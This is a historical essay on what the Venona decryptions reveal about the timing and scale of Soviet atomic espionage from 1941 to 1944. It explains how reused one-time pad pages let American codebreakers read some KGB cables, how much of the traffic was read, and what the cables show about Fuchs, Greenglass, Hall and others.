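# What the Venona Decryptions Show About the Timing and Scale of Soviet Atomic Espionage

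## Soviet atomic espionage and the records it left

Between 1941 and 1949 Soviet intelligence collected secret information about the atomic bomb from people who worked in or close to the British, Canadian and American bomb programs. Much of what historians know about this espionage comes from Venona, the codeword for an American and British effort to read Soviet intelligence telegrams of the 1940s. The US Army started the project on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, its codebreaking center in Virginia. The National Security Agency (NSA), which later took over the Army's codebreaking, ended the project on 1 October 1980. Codebreakers read portions of more than 2,900 telegrams that passed between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad from 1940 to 1948, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a volume of documents that the NSA and the CIA published together.

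Historians of this espionage are trying to establish when Moscow started going after the bomb in earnest and how many people inside the atomic programs supplied information. Reliable evidence is hard to find because the spies had good reason to lie and the archive of the KGB, the Soviet state security service, is still closed.

Historians can date the escalation of Soviet atomic espionage to 1941 if they go by what Moscow knew, 1942 if they go by its orders, or 1944 if they go by the arrival of productive American sources. Moscow first heard of the British atomic work in 1941. A few months later, it made the uranium bomb a leading priority for the KGB's New York office, according to the historian John Earl Haynes in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), recorded by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The KGB then had almost no results in the United States until 1944.

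The number of atomic sources depends on how the term is defined. Here it means people with access to atomic work whose information reached Soviet intelligence, whether or not they knew it. Late in 1941, for example, a physicist at Columbia University gossiped to a friend, a doctor, about the chemist Harold Urey's coming trip to London and a project for a hugely powerful explosive. The doctor was a communist and told the KGB. The physicist did not know this, so he counts as an unwitting source. Couriers and recruiters are a separate category, and including them makes the total much larger.

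### The bomb project in outline

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and any competent physicist could see that it might be used to make an explosive. Britain acted first, deciding in 1941 to begin research on a bomb. An informant in the civil service told the Soviets within days, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, an official history hosted by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, dates the first word to Moscow to September 1941 and identifies John Cairncross as the likely informant. Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, who saw some of the British discussions. In 1993 Cairncross denied having passed the information.

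The American effort took the name Manhattan Project from the Manhattan Engineer District, which the Army created in August 1942. The work went on at many sites. Physicists at Columbia studied gaseous diffusion, a way to separate the rare explosive form of uranium from the common kind, and contractors built the separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, another possible explosive. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, opened in 1943. A British team began joining the Americans late that year, and other British scientists worked on a reactor in Canada.

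The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. OSTI describes the Soviet device as virtually identical in design to the American test bomb, and estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

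### The two services and their vocabulary

Two rival Soviet services ran atomic spies. The larger was the KGB, which took that name only in 1954. During the war it was called the NKVD and then the NKGB, but Benson and Warner, like Haynes, use "KGB" for the whole period. The other was the GRU, the intelligence directorate of the Soviet army's General Staff. KGB officers referred to the GRU in their cables as "the neighbors".

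Each service kept offices abroad, which historians call stations or residencies, inside Soviet embassies, consulates and trade offices. The officers there posed as diplomats or trade staff. Others, called "illegals", lived under false identities and had no visible tie to any Soviet institution. Moscow Center, the headquarters of KGB foreign intelligence, sent the stations orders and questions. The New York station, which worked out of the Soviet consulate, was the most important for atomic matters.

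The KGB's New York station was weak when news of the bomb first reached Moscow. Most of its senior officers had been recalled and shot in Stalin's purges, and by early 1941 only one experienced man remained, as Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The FBI arrested him that May. The KGB still overtook the GRU that year. In 1940 the GRU's New York station had sent three telegrams for every one from the KGB's, but Benson and Warner found that the ratio reversed in 1941.

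The KGB and the GRU told each other little. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who worked for the Manhattan Project at Columbia and then in Chicago, puzzled the KGB for several years because its officers knew him as an ardent communist, yet he kept rebuffing them. He was already working for the GRU, which had told him to turn other approaches away. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* treats him as the first nuclear spy based in the United States. Far less has come out of the GRU's files than out of the KGB's, so a count of sources based on KGB papers will miss most people who, like Hiskey, worked for the GRU.

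Officers replaced most names in their telegrams with cover names. According to *The Venona Story*, an NSA booklet, the State Department was THE BANK, San Francisco was BABYLON and President Roosevelt was KAPITAN. One person could have several cover names over time. Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer, was ANTENNA until September 1944 and LIBERAL afterwards. The KGB also sometimes gave an old cover name to somebody new. Having a cover name is no evidence of spying, as Roosevelt's case shows. Benson (1995), the NSA's internal history of Venona, opens by warning that even a real name in the traffic is not certain proof of clandestine work, since some of the people named were public figures of unquestioned loyalty.

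The most important cover name is ENORMOZ, a Russian rendering of the English word "enormous". The NSA booklet defines it as the Manhattan Project or the atomic bomb. The KGB also used it for its operation against the project and for the file in which it kept the papers.

### The people who recur

- Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist exile in Britain, offered himself to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and later worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos.
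- Theodore Hall, a physicist who had graduated from Harvard at eighteen, volunteered in the autumn of 1944 while on leave from Los Alamos.
- David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, made models of the explosive lenses that set off the plutonium bomb.
- Julius Rosenberg, Greenglass's brother-in-law, ran a network of engineers who passed industrial and military secrets to the KGB.
- Russell McNutt, a civil engineer, took a job at Rosenberg's urging with Kellex, the firm that designed the main gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge.
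- Harry Gold, an American chemist, was the KGB courier who met both Fuchs and Greenglass.
- Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, was the source whom the KGB called ERIC. OSTI's older account has ERIC only as "an Englishman".
- Leonid Kvasnikov, cover name ANTON, was the young engineer who headed the KGB's atomic work in New York.

Five of these eight were atomic sources, while Gold was a courier and Kvasnikov an officer. Rosenberg, though famous as an "atomic spy", never worked for the Manhattan Project. His role in atomic espionage was to recruit McNutt and Greenglass.

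### Cables and pouches

Information from Los Alamos traveled to Moscow in stages. A courier went out to New Mexico, met the source and took the material back to New York. The station there then had two ways to report. It could write a short telegram, encipher it and hand it to a commercial telegraph company. Or it could put the papers themselves into the diplomatic pouch, the sealed bag that official couriers carry between a mission and its government. (The stations had secret radio transmitters as well, apparently for emergencies only.)

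Benson and Warner write that Soviet stations cabled their important messages and sent bulky reports and documents by pouch, "including most of the information acquired by agents". The US Army could collect the telegrams because they passed over commercial circuits, but it had no comparable access to the pouches. The codebreakers were therefore working on the channel that carried less of the agents' information.

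The decrypted atomic telegrams are mostly about people and arrangements. One from December 1944 lists leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. Another from the same year describes Hall's recruitment, and a third gives the first name, age and length of marriage of LIBERAL's wife. On 10 April 1945 Moscow Center told Kvasnikov that a report from Fuchs on the bomb was of great value, and asked for more detail. That telegram shows that the report existed, roughly what it covered and what Moscow thought of it, but does not include the report itself. The cables are therefore good evidence of who was in touch with whom and when, but much weaker evidence of how much a source handed over. A source whose material went by pouch without much discussion could be almost absent from them.

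The decrypted cables are also a small sample. Haynes and Klehr (2009), in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks*, put them at a few thousand out of hundreds of thousands, and note that chance decided which ones were vulnerable to codebreaking. Benson describes the NSA's holdings as four boxes of translations beside some 700,000 messages. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much intelligence was lost, because five groups of users shared the Soviet diplomatic channels (trade officials, diplomats, the KGB, the GRU and naval intelligence), and more than half of the telegrams dealt with trade, mostly American war supplies for the Soviet Union. Intelligence traffic was a small minority. Even so, most of what the stations sent remains unread.

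### The kinds of evidence and when each became public

| Evidence | Public from | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and official inquiries | 1946 | Western investigators and courts, defectors, spies who confessed |
| Venona translations | 1995–96 | Soviet officers in the 1940s, as read by American and British codebreakers |
| Russian documents and memoirs | 1990s | Soviet officials at the time; retired officers decades later |
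| Vassiliev notebooks | 2009 | KGB officers at the time, as copied by a journalist in the 1990s |
| NSA internal history of Venona | In parts from 2004; volumes I and II posted in 2024 | An NSA security officer and a veteran codebreaker |

For almost fifty years the public had to rely on trials and official inquiries for information about Soviet atomic espionage. Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk in Ottawa, defected in the autumn of 1945, and a Canadian government white paper of July 1946 gave Western readers their first official account of wartime Soviet spying. In the same year a British court convicted Alan Nunn May, a physicist from the Canadian project. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, Gold and Greenglass followed within months, and the United States executed Julius Rosenberg and his wife Ethel on 19 June 1953. Prosecutors needed evidence they could present in open court, and the decrypted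 cables were too secret to use. FBI agents questioned Hall in 1951 but had to drop the case. Klehr and Haynes (2019) point out in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that until 1995 only Fuchs and Greenglass were publicly known to have stolen secrets from Los Alamos.

The first Venona translations came out on 11 July 1995, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar (2024). There were forty-nine, all on atomic espionage, and later releases brought the total to about 3,000. The NSA published only the last and best version of each translation and withheld some names for privacy, a few of which it later restored. It kept back the underlying Russian texts, which were still classified when the news site MuckRock asked for them in 2017. Outside scholars therefore have to trust the translators' reading of doubtful words.

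Veterans of Soviet intelligence had begun to publish their own accounts a little earlier. Vladimir Chikov's article on how Soviet spies "split" the American atom appeared in 1991, and the memoir of Pavel Sudoplatov, a wartime KGB chief, appeared in 1994. Some original Soviet documents were released in the same years, and they sometimes contradicted these accounts. Sudoplatov wrote that Soviet spies learned at once of the physicist Enrico Fermi's success with the first reactor. The Federation of American Scientists noted, however, that documents in the book's appendices show Russian experts still waiting for such a result six months later.

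Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, saw KGB files in Moscow between early 1994 and early 1996 under a publishing deal with the Russian foreign intelligence service. He could not photocopy anything, so he copied and summarized the files by hand, filling 1,115 pages. He saw only the first volume of the "Enormous" file on atomic matters, which runs to the end of 1945. *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* begins its notes on that volume with an item of 24 November 1941. *The Haunted Wood* (1999), which Vassiliev wrote with the American historian Allen Weinstein, drew on this research only through summaries from which he had removed most real names. The notebooks became public in 2009. They contain some of the same telegrams that the Venona codebreakers worked on, with the gaps in the decryptions filled in.

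The release of the NSA's internal history is harder to date. Robert Louis Benson of the agency's security office wrote most of it, with help from the codebreaker Cecil Phillips, and the NSA circulated it as a top secret study in March 1995. A release list from the NSA (2025) gives 20 September 2024 as the upload date for volumes I and II. But stamps on the pages show that the agency released the introduction in February 2004, another thirty-two pages in September 2006 and most of the rest of volume I later, probably in 2016. For that volume, at least, 2024 is only the date of a new posting. The list has no entry for volume III, which covers the GRU, but it includes more Venona papers, on the Rosenberg case, which the agency released in March 2025.

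## How the cables were read and which ones stayed unreadable

Benson and Warner stress that the Venona telegrams differ from the rest of the traffic because of a flaw in their encipherment, not because they share a date, origin or subject. Before using them to date Soviet interest in the bomb, one has to know what the flaw was, which cables it affected, and which of those cables the Army had collected.

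### Codebook and pad

A KGB code clerk disguised each message twice. He first looked up every word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down its four-digit number, called a code group. The book had room for just under 10,000 code groups. For names and foreign words not in the book, he used a supplementary table of numbers for letters. A codebook alone gives weak protection, because common groups recur and somebody may steal the book.

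In the second step, the clerk enciphered the code groups with a one-time pad, a set of sheets of random digits. Only two copies of each pad were supposed to exist, one at the station and one in Moscow. The clerk added pad digits to code digits one at a time without carrying, so 7 plus 5 made 2, not 12. His colleague in Moscow took the same page, subtracted without borrowing and looked up the results in the codebook. Gouzenko, the GRU clerk who defected in Ottawa, told an American questioner that the KGB made the pads for every Soviet agency. According to Benson's summary of his account, a pad had 35 or 50 pages of 250 digits each.

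Such a system is unbreakable as long as clerks use each page once. Suppose a codebreaker has the enciphered group 7234. If the pad digits are random, each of the roughly 10,000 code groups is equally likely to have produced it, so neither more effort nor faster machines can help. Gouzenko described the procedure accurately and brought out the original text of some GRU telegrams, but Arlington Hall could not read the traffic because it did not have the pads.

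Two messages enciphered with the same pad page can be vulnerable. In the example below, a KGB clerk in New York and a clerk in a Soviet trade office in Washington have received identical pages. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the pad digits are in groups of four rather than the five used in real pads.

| Step | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| KGB code groups | 0950 | 2471 |
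| Pad digits | 7384 | 1925 |
| **KGB telegram as sent** | **7234** | **3396** |
| Trade code groups | 6183 | 3306 |
| Same pad digits | 7384 | 1925 |
| **Trade telegram as sent** | **3467** | **4221** |
| KGB telegram minus Trade telegram | 4877 | 9175 |
| KGB code groups minus Trade code groups | 4877 | 9175 |

The last two rows agree because the same pad was added to both telegrams and cancels out. If K is the KGB code group, T the Trade code group and P the pad, then (K + P) − (T + P) = K − T. A codebreaker can therefore work out the difference, 4877, from the two telegrams as sent, without knowing any of the pad.

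Thousands of pairs of code groups differ by 4877, so the codebreaker has to guess one of the two groups. If she suspects that the trade office's telegram began with 6183, she adds that to 4877 and gets 0950 as the KGB's group. She also gets the pad digits, 7384, by subtracting 6183 from the first group of the Trade telegram. A right guess tends to produce groups that turn up elsewhere in KGB traffic rather than meaningless ones, and it makes the next guess easier.

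Trade telegrams suited this work very well. Samuel Chew, an English professor who joined the Russian unit in April 1945, discovered that many of them listed goods and quantities in a fixed order, with totals that served as checks. Other analysts had found that each later part of a long telegram opened with the number of the part before it, so they could predict the first four groups with near certainty. The shipping lists themselves had little intelligence value, but by luck the New York KGB's telegrams shared most of their duplicated pages with Trade messages from Washington, which Benson describes as the most stereotyped of all the diplomatic traffic.

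### The duplicate pages and how analysts found them

Accounts of Venona usually say that the duplication began in early 1942 and involved about 35,000 pages. Benson says only that it happened some time after the German invasion of 22 June 1941, and he thinks the pressure of the German advance was probably the cause. The KGB's pad-making center produced one extra set of certain pads and issued it to other users. For instance, the original set might go to the New York station and Moscow Center, and the extra set to the Soviet purchasing commission in Washington and the trade ministry. Each clerk used his pages once, as instructed, and had no way of knowing that other users had the same pages.

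Analysts at Arlington Hall called two telegrams enciphered with the same pad page a match, and they had to look for matches without knowing that any existed. In October 1943 the unit had the machine section punch the first and last five groups of 10,000 Trade telegrams onto cards and compare them. Lieutenant Richard Hallock, a scholar of ancient Near Eastern languages in civilian life, probably started this work. The comparison produced seven long matches. Two colleagues, Frank Lewis and Karl Elmquist, then noticed that telegrams sent before and after the matched ones often matched as well. Hallock kept looking for pages used three or more times, which would have been much easier to solve, but there were none.

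Fortunately, the sample came mostly from Washington Trade traffic of 1942 and early 1943. Cecil Phillips, who joined the unit in 1944, believed that the same test on telegrams from late 1943 and early 1944 would have found nothing.

Arlington Hall broke into KGB traffic a year later. The recipient of each telegram had to know which pad page to use, and until the spring of 1944 KGB clerks indicated this with a disguised page number. From 1 May, Moscow Center ordered them to copy the first group of the pad page, unenciphered, at the head of the message. This would have been harmless if every pad were unique, because one group of random digits reveals nothing about the next. But some pads had been duplicated, so the group could link a message to another enciphered with the same page. Arlington Hall already had a file of pad groups worked out from the predictable openings of Trade telegrams.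 In November 1944 the cryptanalyst Genevieve Feinstein realized that the new opening groups might be raw pad digits, and clerks began checking them against the file. Within days they had found several hundred reused pages. Phillips ranked the 1 May order as the KGB's second most important contribution to the codebreakers, after the duplicate pads.

Moscow's reason for the change is unclear. A White House aide, Lauchlin Currie, had warned the Soviets that spring that the Americans were close to breaking their code, according to Elizabeth Bentley, a KGB courier who went to the FBI in 1945. Currie denied it, and Benson could not establish a connection.

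Reuse of pad pages was never common. By the end of 1944 Arlington Hall held about 150,000 telegrams across all Soviet diplomatic systems, and about a tenth of them involved duplicated pages. It collected roughly 700,000 more in the next five years, but only about 15,000 of those, or 2 percent, involved duplicates. Pads could also lie unused for years. Telegrams between Moscow and the Canberra station from 1945 to 1948 matched Washington traffic of 1943, so the date a duplicate was made is a poor guide to when it would expose a message.

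### Rebuilding the codebook

Removing the pad leaves code groups whose meaning is still unknown. Meredith Gardner, a linguist who had taught German and Spanish, did most of the work of finding out what they stood for. When he began on the KGB material in the summer of 1946, his colleagues had uncovered about 2,000 code groups, half of them doubtful, and knew the meaning of about twenty. He inferred meanings from each group's position and frequency. Some groups appeared where punctuation would, some opened or closed messages, and some regularly stood beside numbers.

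Meredith Gardner began with passages where English words had been spelled out. On about 31 July 1946 he guessed that one string of letters in a telegram of August 1944 stood for "Defense will not win wars", spelled phonetically in the Russian alphabet. His superiors then moved him to Bulgarian traffic for three months. He came back on 4 November and proposed 86 new meanings in two weeks, of which 82 proved right. On 13 December he broke the table for spelling and could read part of a telegram about Roosevelt's chances of re-election. A week later he had read part of a list of atomic scientists.

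Progress was still slow. According to the NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of the same internal history, Gardner's unit had worked out about 200 meanings by November 1946, 4,144 by April 1949, and eventually more than 8,400 of the 10,000. The analysts did this without seeing a copy of the book.

The printed translations mark two kinds of gap, which correspond to the two layers of the cipher. "Unrecovered" groups are ones that analysts could in principle still solve, because they have a matching pad page but have not yet established the code group or its meaning. "Unrecoverable" groups lie on a pad page for which nobody has found a duplicate, so analysts cannot remove the pad digits. Since a long telegram used several pages, one message may be readable at one end and blank at the other. Unrecovered gaps shrank as Gardner's list of meanings grew, which is why analysts reissued most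 translations at least once and one of them eight times. Unrecoverable gaps could be filled only if a new match turned up. Because of these gaps, a subject missing from a translation may still have been in the original telegram.

The KGB introduced Gardner's codebook in November or December 1943 and used it for two years. Telegrams from earlier in the war used another codebook, POBJEDA ("Victory"), which was harder to reconstruct because its numbers did not follow alphabetical order. Analysts made no progress on it until Chew and Phillips made the first break in December 1953.

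Americans had held part of that older book since 1945. Soviet consular staff in Petsamo, Finland, had tried to burn it on 22 June 1941. The Finns took what was left, the Germans acquired a photocopy, and an American team found it in a castle in Saxony in the last days of the war in Europe. For years nobody at Arlington Hall recognized it as a KGB codebook. It became useful only after the break of 1953, as Benson explained in a monograph attached to Crowell's *Note to DCI* (1995).

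Popular histories often treat the burned codebook as the key to the whole achievement. Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes*, a long critical review on an intelligence history website, traces one such version to a 1980 book that says the charred remains came from a Finnish battlefield. The review suggests that the 1980 book confused two captured codebooks, one burned and one with a supposed bullet hole. Gardner did study the one with the supposed bullet hole, which had belonged to Soviet security troops, to learn what vocabulary to expect. Benson, who saw only a photocopy of it, thought the hole was probably an ink blot.

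KGB telegrams from before the end of 1943 were harder to read than later ones, which matters for the question of timing. They had fewer duplicated pages, and even when analysts found a match, they had to reconstruct a harder codebook, which they started on seven years after its successor. The largest group of translated telegrams between the United States and Moscow dates from 1 May 1944 onward, especially from the rest of that year.

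### Translations by year, month and lane

For the second volume of the internal history, Benson and Phillips went through the NSA's message logs and estimated how much of the KGB's traffic the codebreakers had read. They counted by lane, meaning one cable route in one direction. Their figures for telegrams from the New York and Washington stations to Moscow are these:

| Lane and year | Sent (estimated) | Copied by the US | Matched | Translated | Translated, % of sent |
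|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1939–41 | over 1,000 | a minority | almost none | 1 | about 0.1 |
| New York, 1942 | 1,277 | 496 | very few | 23 | 1.8 |
| New York, 1943 | 1,356 | 1,007 | 479 | 205 | 15 |
| New York, 1944 | 860 | practically all | 601 | 418 | 48.6 |
| New York, 1945 | 1,199 | not stated | 87 | 51 | 4.2 |
| Washington, 1945 | 2,338 | not stated | 57 | 36 | 1.5 |

A telegram could not be read if the Army had no copy of it, if its pad pages had no duplicate, or if the analysts could not make sense of a match. The causes differed from year to year. Missing copies were a severe problem in 1942, when the United States copied only 39 percent of what the New York station sent. After Pearl Harbor the cable companies had to give the wartime censor a copy of every foreign telegram, and the Army seems to have relied on those copies and cut back its own interception. For unexplained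 reasons, there are fewer censorship copies from the end of January to the middle of May 1942. Hundreds of KGB and GRU telegrams from that year are missing.

For 1943, the Army had three-quarters of the traffic and matches for nearly half of what it held. The older codebook was now the main obstacle, and analysts translated only 43 percent of the matched messages. For 1944, they translated 70 percent of the matched messages. By then the Army was copying about 97 percent of all Soviet diplomatic traffic from New York, Gardner's codebook was in use, and the pads contained more duplicates than in any other year. Matches became scarce in 1945. Half of the New York translations for that year are of messages sent in January, probably because the station had used up most of its duplicated pages.

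Annual figures also hide how patchy the coverage was within a year. The New York translations for 1943 fall as follows:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 78 | 56 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

These add up to 202, not the 205 that Benson gives for the year, and he does not explain the difference. By either total, about four-fifths of the translations come from May, June and July, and only three come from the first four months. The station sent more than a hundred telegrams in an average month, so the scarcity of translations from the winter of 1943 does not mean that it was nearly inactive then.

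Many accounts of Venona repeat the same series for the share of traffic read: 1.8 percent for 1942, 15 for 1943, 49 for 1944 and 1.5 for 1945. The first three figures are for New York traffic, but the last is for Washington traffic. The New York figure for 1945 is 4.2 percent, so the fall after 1944 is real but smaller than the series shows.

The two stations can reasonably be counted together, since New York handled Washington's cables until the Washington station began sending its own in 1943. Washington sent 17 telegrams that year and 410 in 1944, and nobody has read any of them. Together the stations sent 1,373 telegrams in 1943, 1,270 in 1944 and 3,537 in 1945. About 15 percent of the telegrams from 1943 have been translated, 33 percent of those from 1944 and 2.5 percent of those from 1945. The number translated therefore doubled from 1943 to 1944, although traffic fell slightly, and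 then dropped by four-fifths in 1945, when traffic nearly tripled.

Telegrams from Moscow to New York matter at least as much for reconstructing Moscow's priorities, because they carried the orders, but very few are readable. Analysts translated 18 telegrams from Moscow to the KGB's New York station, its main one for atomic espionage, for 1942, 4 for 1943, 2 for 1944 and 68 for 1945, half of them from March. Only six are therefore readable from the two years when the Manhattan Project built its plants and Los Alamos began full-scale work. The absence of new atomic orders in the decrypted cables from 1943 and 1944 is almost no evidence that Moscow sent none.

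Codebreakers had more success with the KGB's San Francisco station. There are 24 translations of telegrams it sent in 1943, 96 from 1944, 82 from 1945 and 24 from 1946. Benson and Phillips did not calculate a success rate but thought it "quite high".

All these percentages depend on estimates of how much the Soviets sent. Each telegram carried an outer serial number, but the KGB, the GRU and the real consulate in New York shared one sequence. A telegram numbered 850 in mid-June shows how many all three had sent since January, and the KGB's share has to be estimated from ratios. One numbered telegram could also contain several messages on unrelated subjects. Benson adds that the percentages depend on which telegrams it is fair to count, since those from 1941 had no chance of a match. He wrote partly to answer Peter Wright, a former British counterintelligence officer who had claimed in his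 memoir *Spycatcher* that the codebreakers read less than 1 percent of the traffic. Wright's figure is far too low for New York in 1943 and 1944 but close to the truth for Washington.

Outsiders would find a recount difficult. Coldspur notes that anyone can estimate the volume of traffic on a lane from the serial numbers, but that the translations are scattered across several incomplete collections. It also complains that the NSA's current online index stops at the letter M and omits about half of the documents.

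### London and the GRU

The worst gap is London, where the Soviets first learned of the atomic bomb. Almost all the wartime traffic between Moscow and the KGB's London station is missing, so the codebreakers had almost nothing to match. This is partly because of how the messages were sent. In the United States, commercial companies carried Soviet telegrams and kept copies. The embassy in London also had its own radio link, which the British could intercept only by assigning scarce wartime operators to it.

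British policy also left fewer cables to read. Britain stopped work on most Soviet ciphers after the German invasion made the Soviet Union an ally, though the records conflict on when the order took effect and whether it covered collection. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later recalled that his organization had "a room full" of unsorted Russian traffic and threw it away. Benson could not determine whether this happened in 1941 or as late as 1945. By August 1945 the British had only three or four months' worth of Russian diplomatic traffic, and none of the cables to or from London.

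The surviving London KGB traffic covers essentially one week in September 1945, and most of it is Moscow's side of the exchange. Analysts matched those telegrams with New York KGB messages at the end of 1949, but struggled to read them because both messages in each pair used the same KGB codebook and neither was a predictable shipping list. Venona contains almost nothing from the London station on the KGB's wartime atomic sources in Britain, such as Broda.

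The GRU's traffic is not much more readable. Codebreakers could read none of the estimated 992 telegrams that its New York station sent in 1940, and its 1942 cables were harder to match than the KGB's. Analysts got into the GRU's systems later, but the NSA's chapter describes the exploitable volume on the American lanes as comparatively modest. London is a partial exception. The NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #5* counts about 260 exploitable GRU telegrams between London and Moscow from 1940–41 and 1945–47, but there are none from the years between, which cover nearly all of the Manhattan Project. The GRU in London had used an emergency variant of the cipher in 1940–41, which is how codebreakers found one early reference to Fuchs, from August 1941.

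The fullest coverage comes from places that mattered much less to Moscow. Cables from Canberra, a small station, are readable on and off from 1943 to 1948, a longer period than for any other station, and yielded more than 200 translations. Stockholm produced over 450 for the three Soviet intelligence services together. Montevideo and Bogotá account for about 150 KGB translations between them, far more than London. The number of readable cables depended on where duplicated pads had gone and who had kept copies of the telegrams, so it doesn't show how much each country mattered to the KGB. For the same reason, the 1944 peak in readable New York cables does not by itself show that espionage there peaked that year.

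## What the decrypted cables show about timing

Benson's chapter on atomic espionage in the NSA's internal history sets out most of the relevant cables, largely in date order. He included cables that mention ENORMOZ, clearly refer to it or name agents who worked on it, and he warned that the list was incomplete. The earliest is a New York telegram of 21 June 1943, sent ten months after the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District. The chapter deals with espionage in the United States, however, and the London traffic contains much older evidence of Soviet interest in the bomb.

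### London in 1941

On 10 August 1941 the GRU's London station reported a meeting that its officer Simon Kremer had held two days earlier. Kremer had met either "Doctor Fuchs" or a former acquaintance of Fuchs. The Russian text allows both readings, and the translators found no technical reason to prefer one. The translation is in the CIA's *Selected Venona Messages*.

The rest of the cable survives in fragments that mention Birmingham, where Fuchs had started research at the end of May, and papers that would go to Canada "for industrial production". They also mention Professor Heisenberg in Leipzig and a quantity of dynamite in tons. No word for uranium or the atom survives, and the translators called the cable a "probable reference" to the atomic project. The NSA wrote without qualification in a later monograph that the GRU had learned from Fuchs about early efforts to build the bomb. The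 NSA's claim is very likely right, given where Fuchs was working.

The cable is 22 months older than the first one on Benson's list. It also predates September 1941, when, according to OSTI, Moscow first got word of the British work. The translators took its closing phrase to mean that a written report would follow when someone could carry it. The translations include no reply from Moscow, so the cable shows when news about a bomb arrived, but not whether or when Moscow decided to look for more.

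Two KGB cables from London in September 1941 might be just as important, but they are almost entirely unreadable. Both appear in the Wilson Center's *London KGB–Moscow Center Cables* (2011), and each opens with "Material from" a source called LIST before breaking off into more than 180 unrecoverable groups. The translators rendered the name as LEAF. But *List* is also the Russian spelling of the composer Liszt, and Vassiliev gives "Liszt" as a cover name of John Cairncross, through whom Moscow wanted to check a report on uranium-235 late that year. The cables could therefore contain some of the first news of the British project, or something else entirely. The only legible words after the openings are a surname and "in Bulgaria", and the translators noticed that the KGB later used the same opening for stolen British diplomatic telegrams.

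### New York in 1943

Telegram No. 961, dated 21 June 1943, concerns an agent called KVANT (QUANTUM), whose identity remained uncertain for decades. He came to Washington on 14 June. The Soviet ambassador's deputy, Andrei Gromyko, received him by arrangement and passed him to a KGB officer. QUANTUM said that his materials were valuable and that he expected money for them, and the KGB gave him 300 dollars.

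The legible text of No. 961 does not indicate what the materials were. Benson could tell only from the next message, a three-part telegram of 22–23 June. That telegram is a Russian translation of an English text on separating "ENORMOZ", evidently uranium, by repeatedly vaporizing and condensing it, and it includes the only formula in Venona. The station normally sent technical papers by pouch, so Benson suspects that the KGB was too excited to wait.

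The New York station and Moscow Center had probably been writing to each other about the bomb for some time before these telegrams, in cables that have not been decrypted or in letters sent by pouch. QUANTUM had an appointment, and the legible part of the report uses the word ENORMOZ as though Moscow already knew it. However, more than 300 code groups are missing, and they may have included an explanation.

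On 12 August 1943 the GRU's New York station told Moscow about large-scale experimental work for the War Department at the "Radiation Laboratories" in California. A "progressive professor" worked there, and the station knew of a Communist Party member through whom the GRU could approach him. The cable does not report that the GRU had done so. It places the laboratory in Sacramento, although it was in Berkeley. This is the only GRU cable on atomic energy in Benson's chapter. NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #4* counts about fifty translations from that station for 1943, so the atomic share is about 2 percent, slightly below the KGB's for that year.

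The last KGB cable on the atomic project in 1943 is dated 27 August. In it, New York referred back to its June report of QUANTUM's information, but the rest of the cable is almost all gaps. The translations contain nothing more on the project until February 1944, though only 29 exist for the last four months of 1943.

### Fuchs and FOGEL, February to August 1944

Harry Gold met Klaus Fuchs on 5 February 1944, and four days later Kvasnikov described the meeting to Moscow in cable No. 195, answering a telegram that the codebreakers do not have. Fuchs was pleasant but cautious, and Gold satisfied himself that Fuchs knew whom he was dealing with. Fuchs said that the US Army controlled the project, which was pursuing two methods of separating isotopes. The London cable of 1941 shows that Fuchs had begun spying earlier, so the meeting with Gold was only the start of his work with a new courier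 in a new country.

A second source, FOGEL, later called PERS, appears on 11 February, when he had already supplied a report on ENORMOZ. The translation preserves one phrase of the report, between gaps of 163 and 305 groups. In June, New York sent by post two secret plans of an ENORMOZ plant that FOGEL had provided. Because he was already delivering reports when he first appears, the cables do not show when he was recruited.

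The cables of that spring and summer follow Fuchs month by month:

- On 8 May New York reported his complaint that the Americans were unwilling to share secrets with the British mission.
- On 15 June he handed over the third part of a technical report and expected to leave the country within six weeks.
- On 25 July the station asked permission to pay him 500 dollars for almost half a year's work.
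- On 29 August it admitted that it had lost him. Fuchs had missed a meeting on 5 August, Gold had missed the next one, and someone at Fuchs's apartment said that he had gone to Britain. He had in fact gone to Los Alamos.

The station was also looking for new people. In May it proposed using the wife of a Communist Party leader in Chicago to reach a man named Ramsay, possibly the physicist Norman Ramsey of Los Alamos.

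### The autumn of 1944

The densest run of atomic cables starts on 21 September. Julius Rosenberg had initially recommended his wife's sister-in-law, Ruth Greenglass, because the KGB wanted a safe apartment. In the same cable, New York reported that her husband David was working at the ENORMOZ plant near Santa Fe. New York also asked whether it could use Rosenberg to get leads from a Communist Party contact about other people on the project. By 14 November Ruth had agreed to help recruit David and was due to leave for New Mexico on the 22nd. On 16 December Kvasnikov reported that David was willing and had already thought about it himself.

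Theodore Hall's recruitment overlapped with this. A cable of 12 November describes how he gave a KGB contact a report on Los Alamos and the names of important scientists. He had to return to the laboratory in two days, so the New York station decided on its own to establish contact with him and told Moscow afterwards. A month later the station was worried about routing too much of the atomic work through Gold alone.

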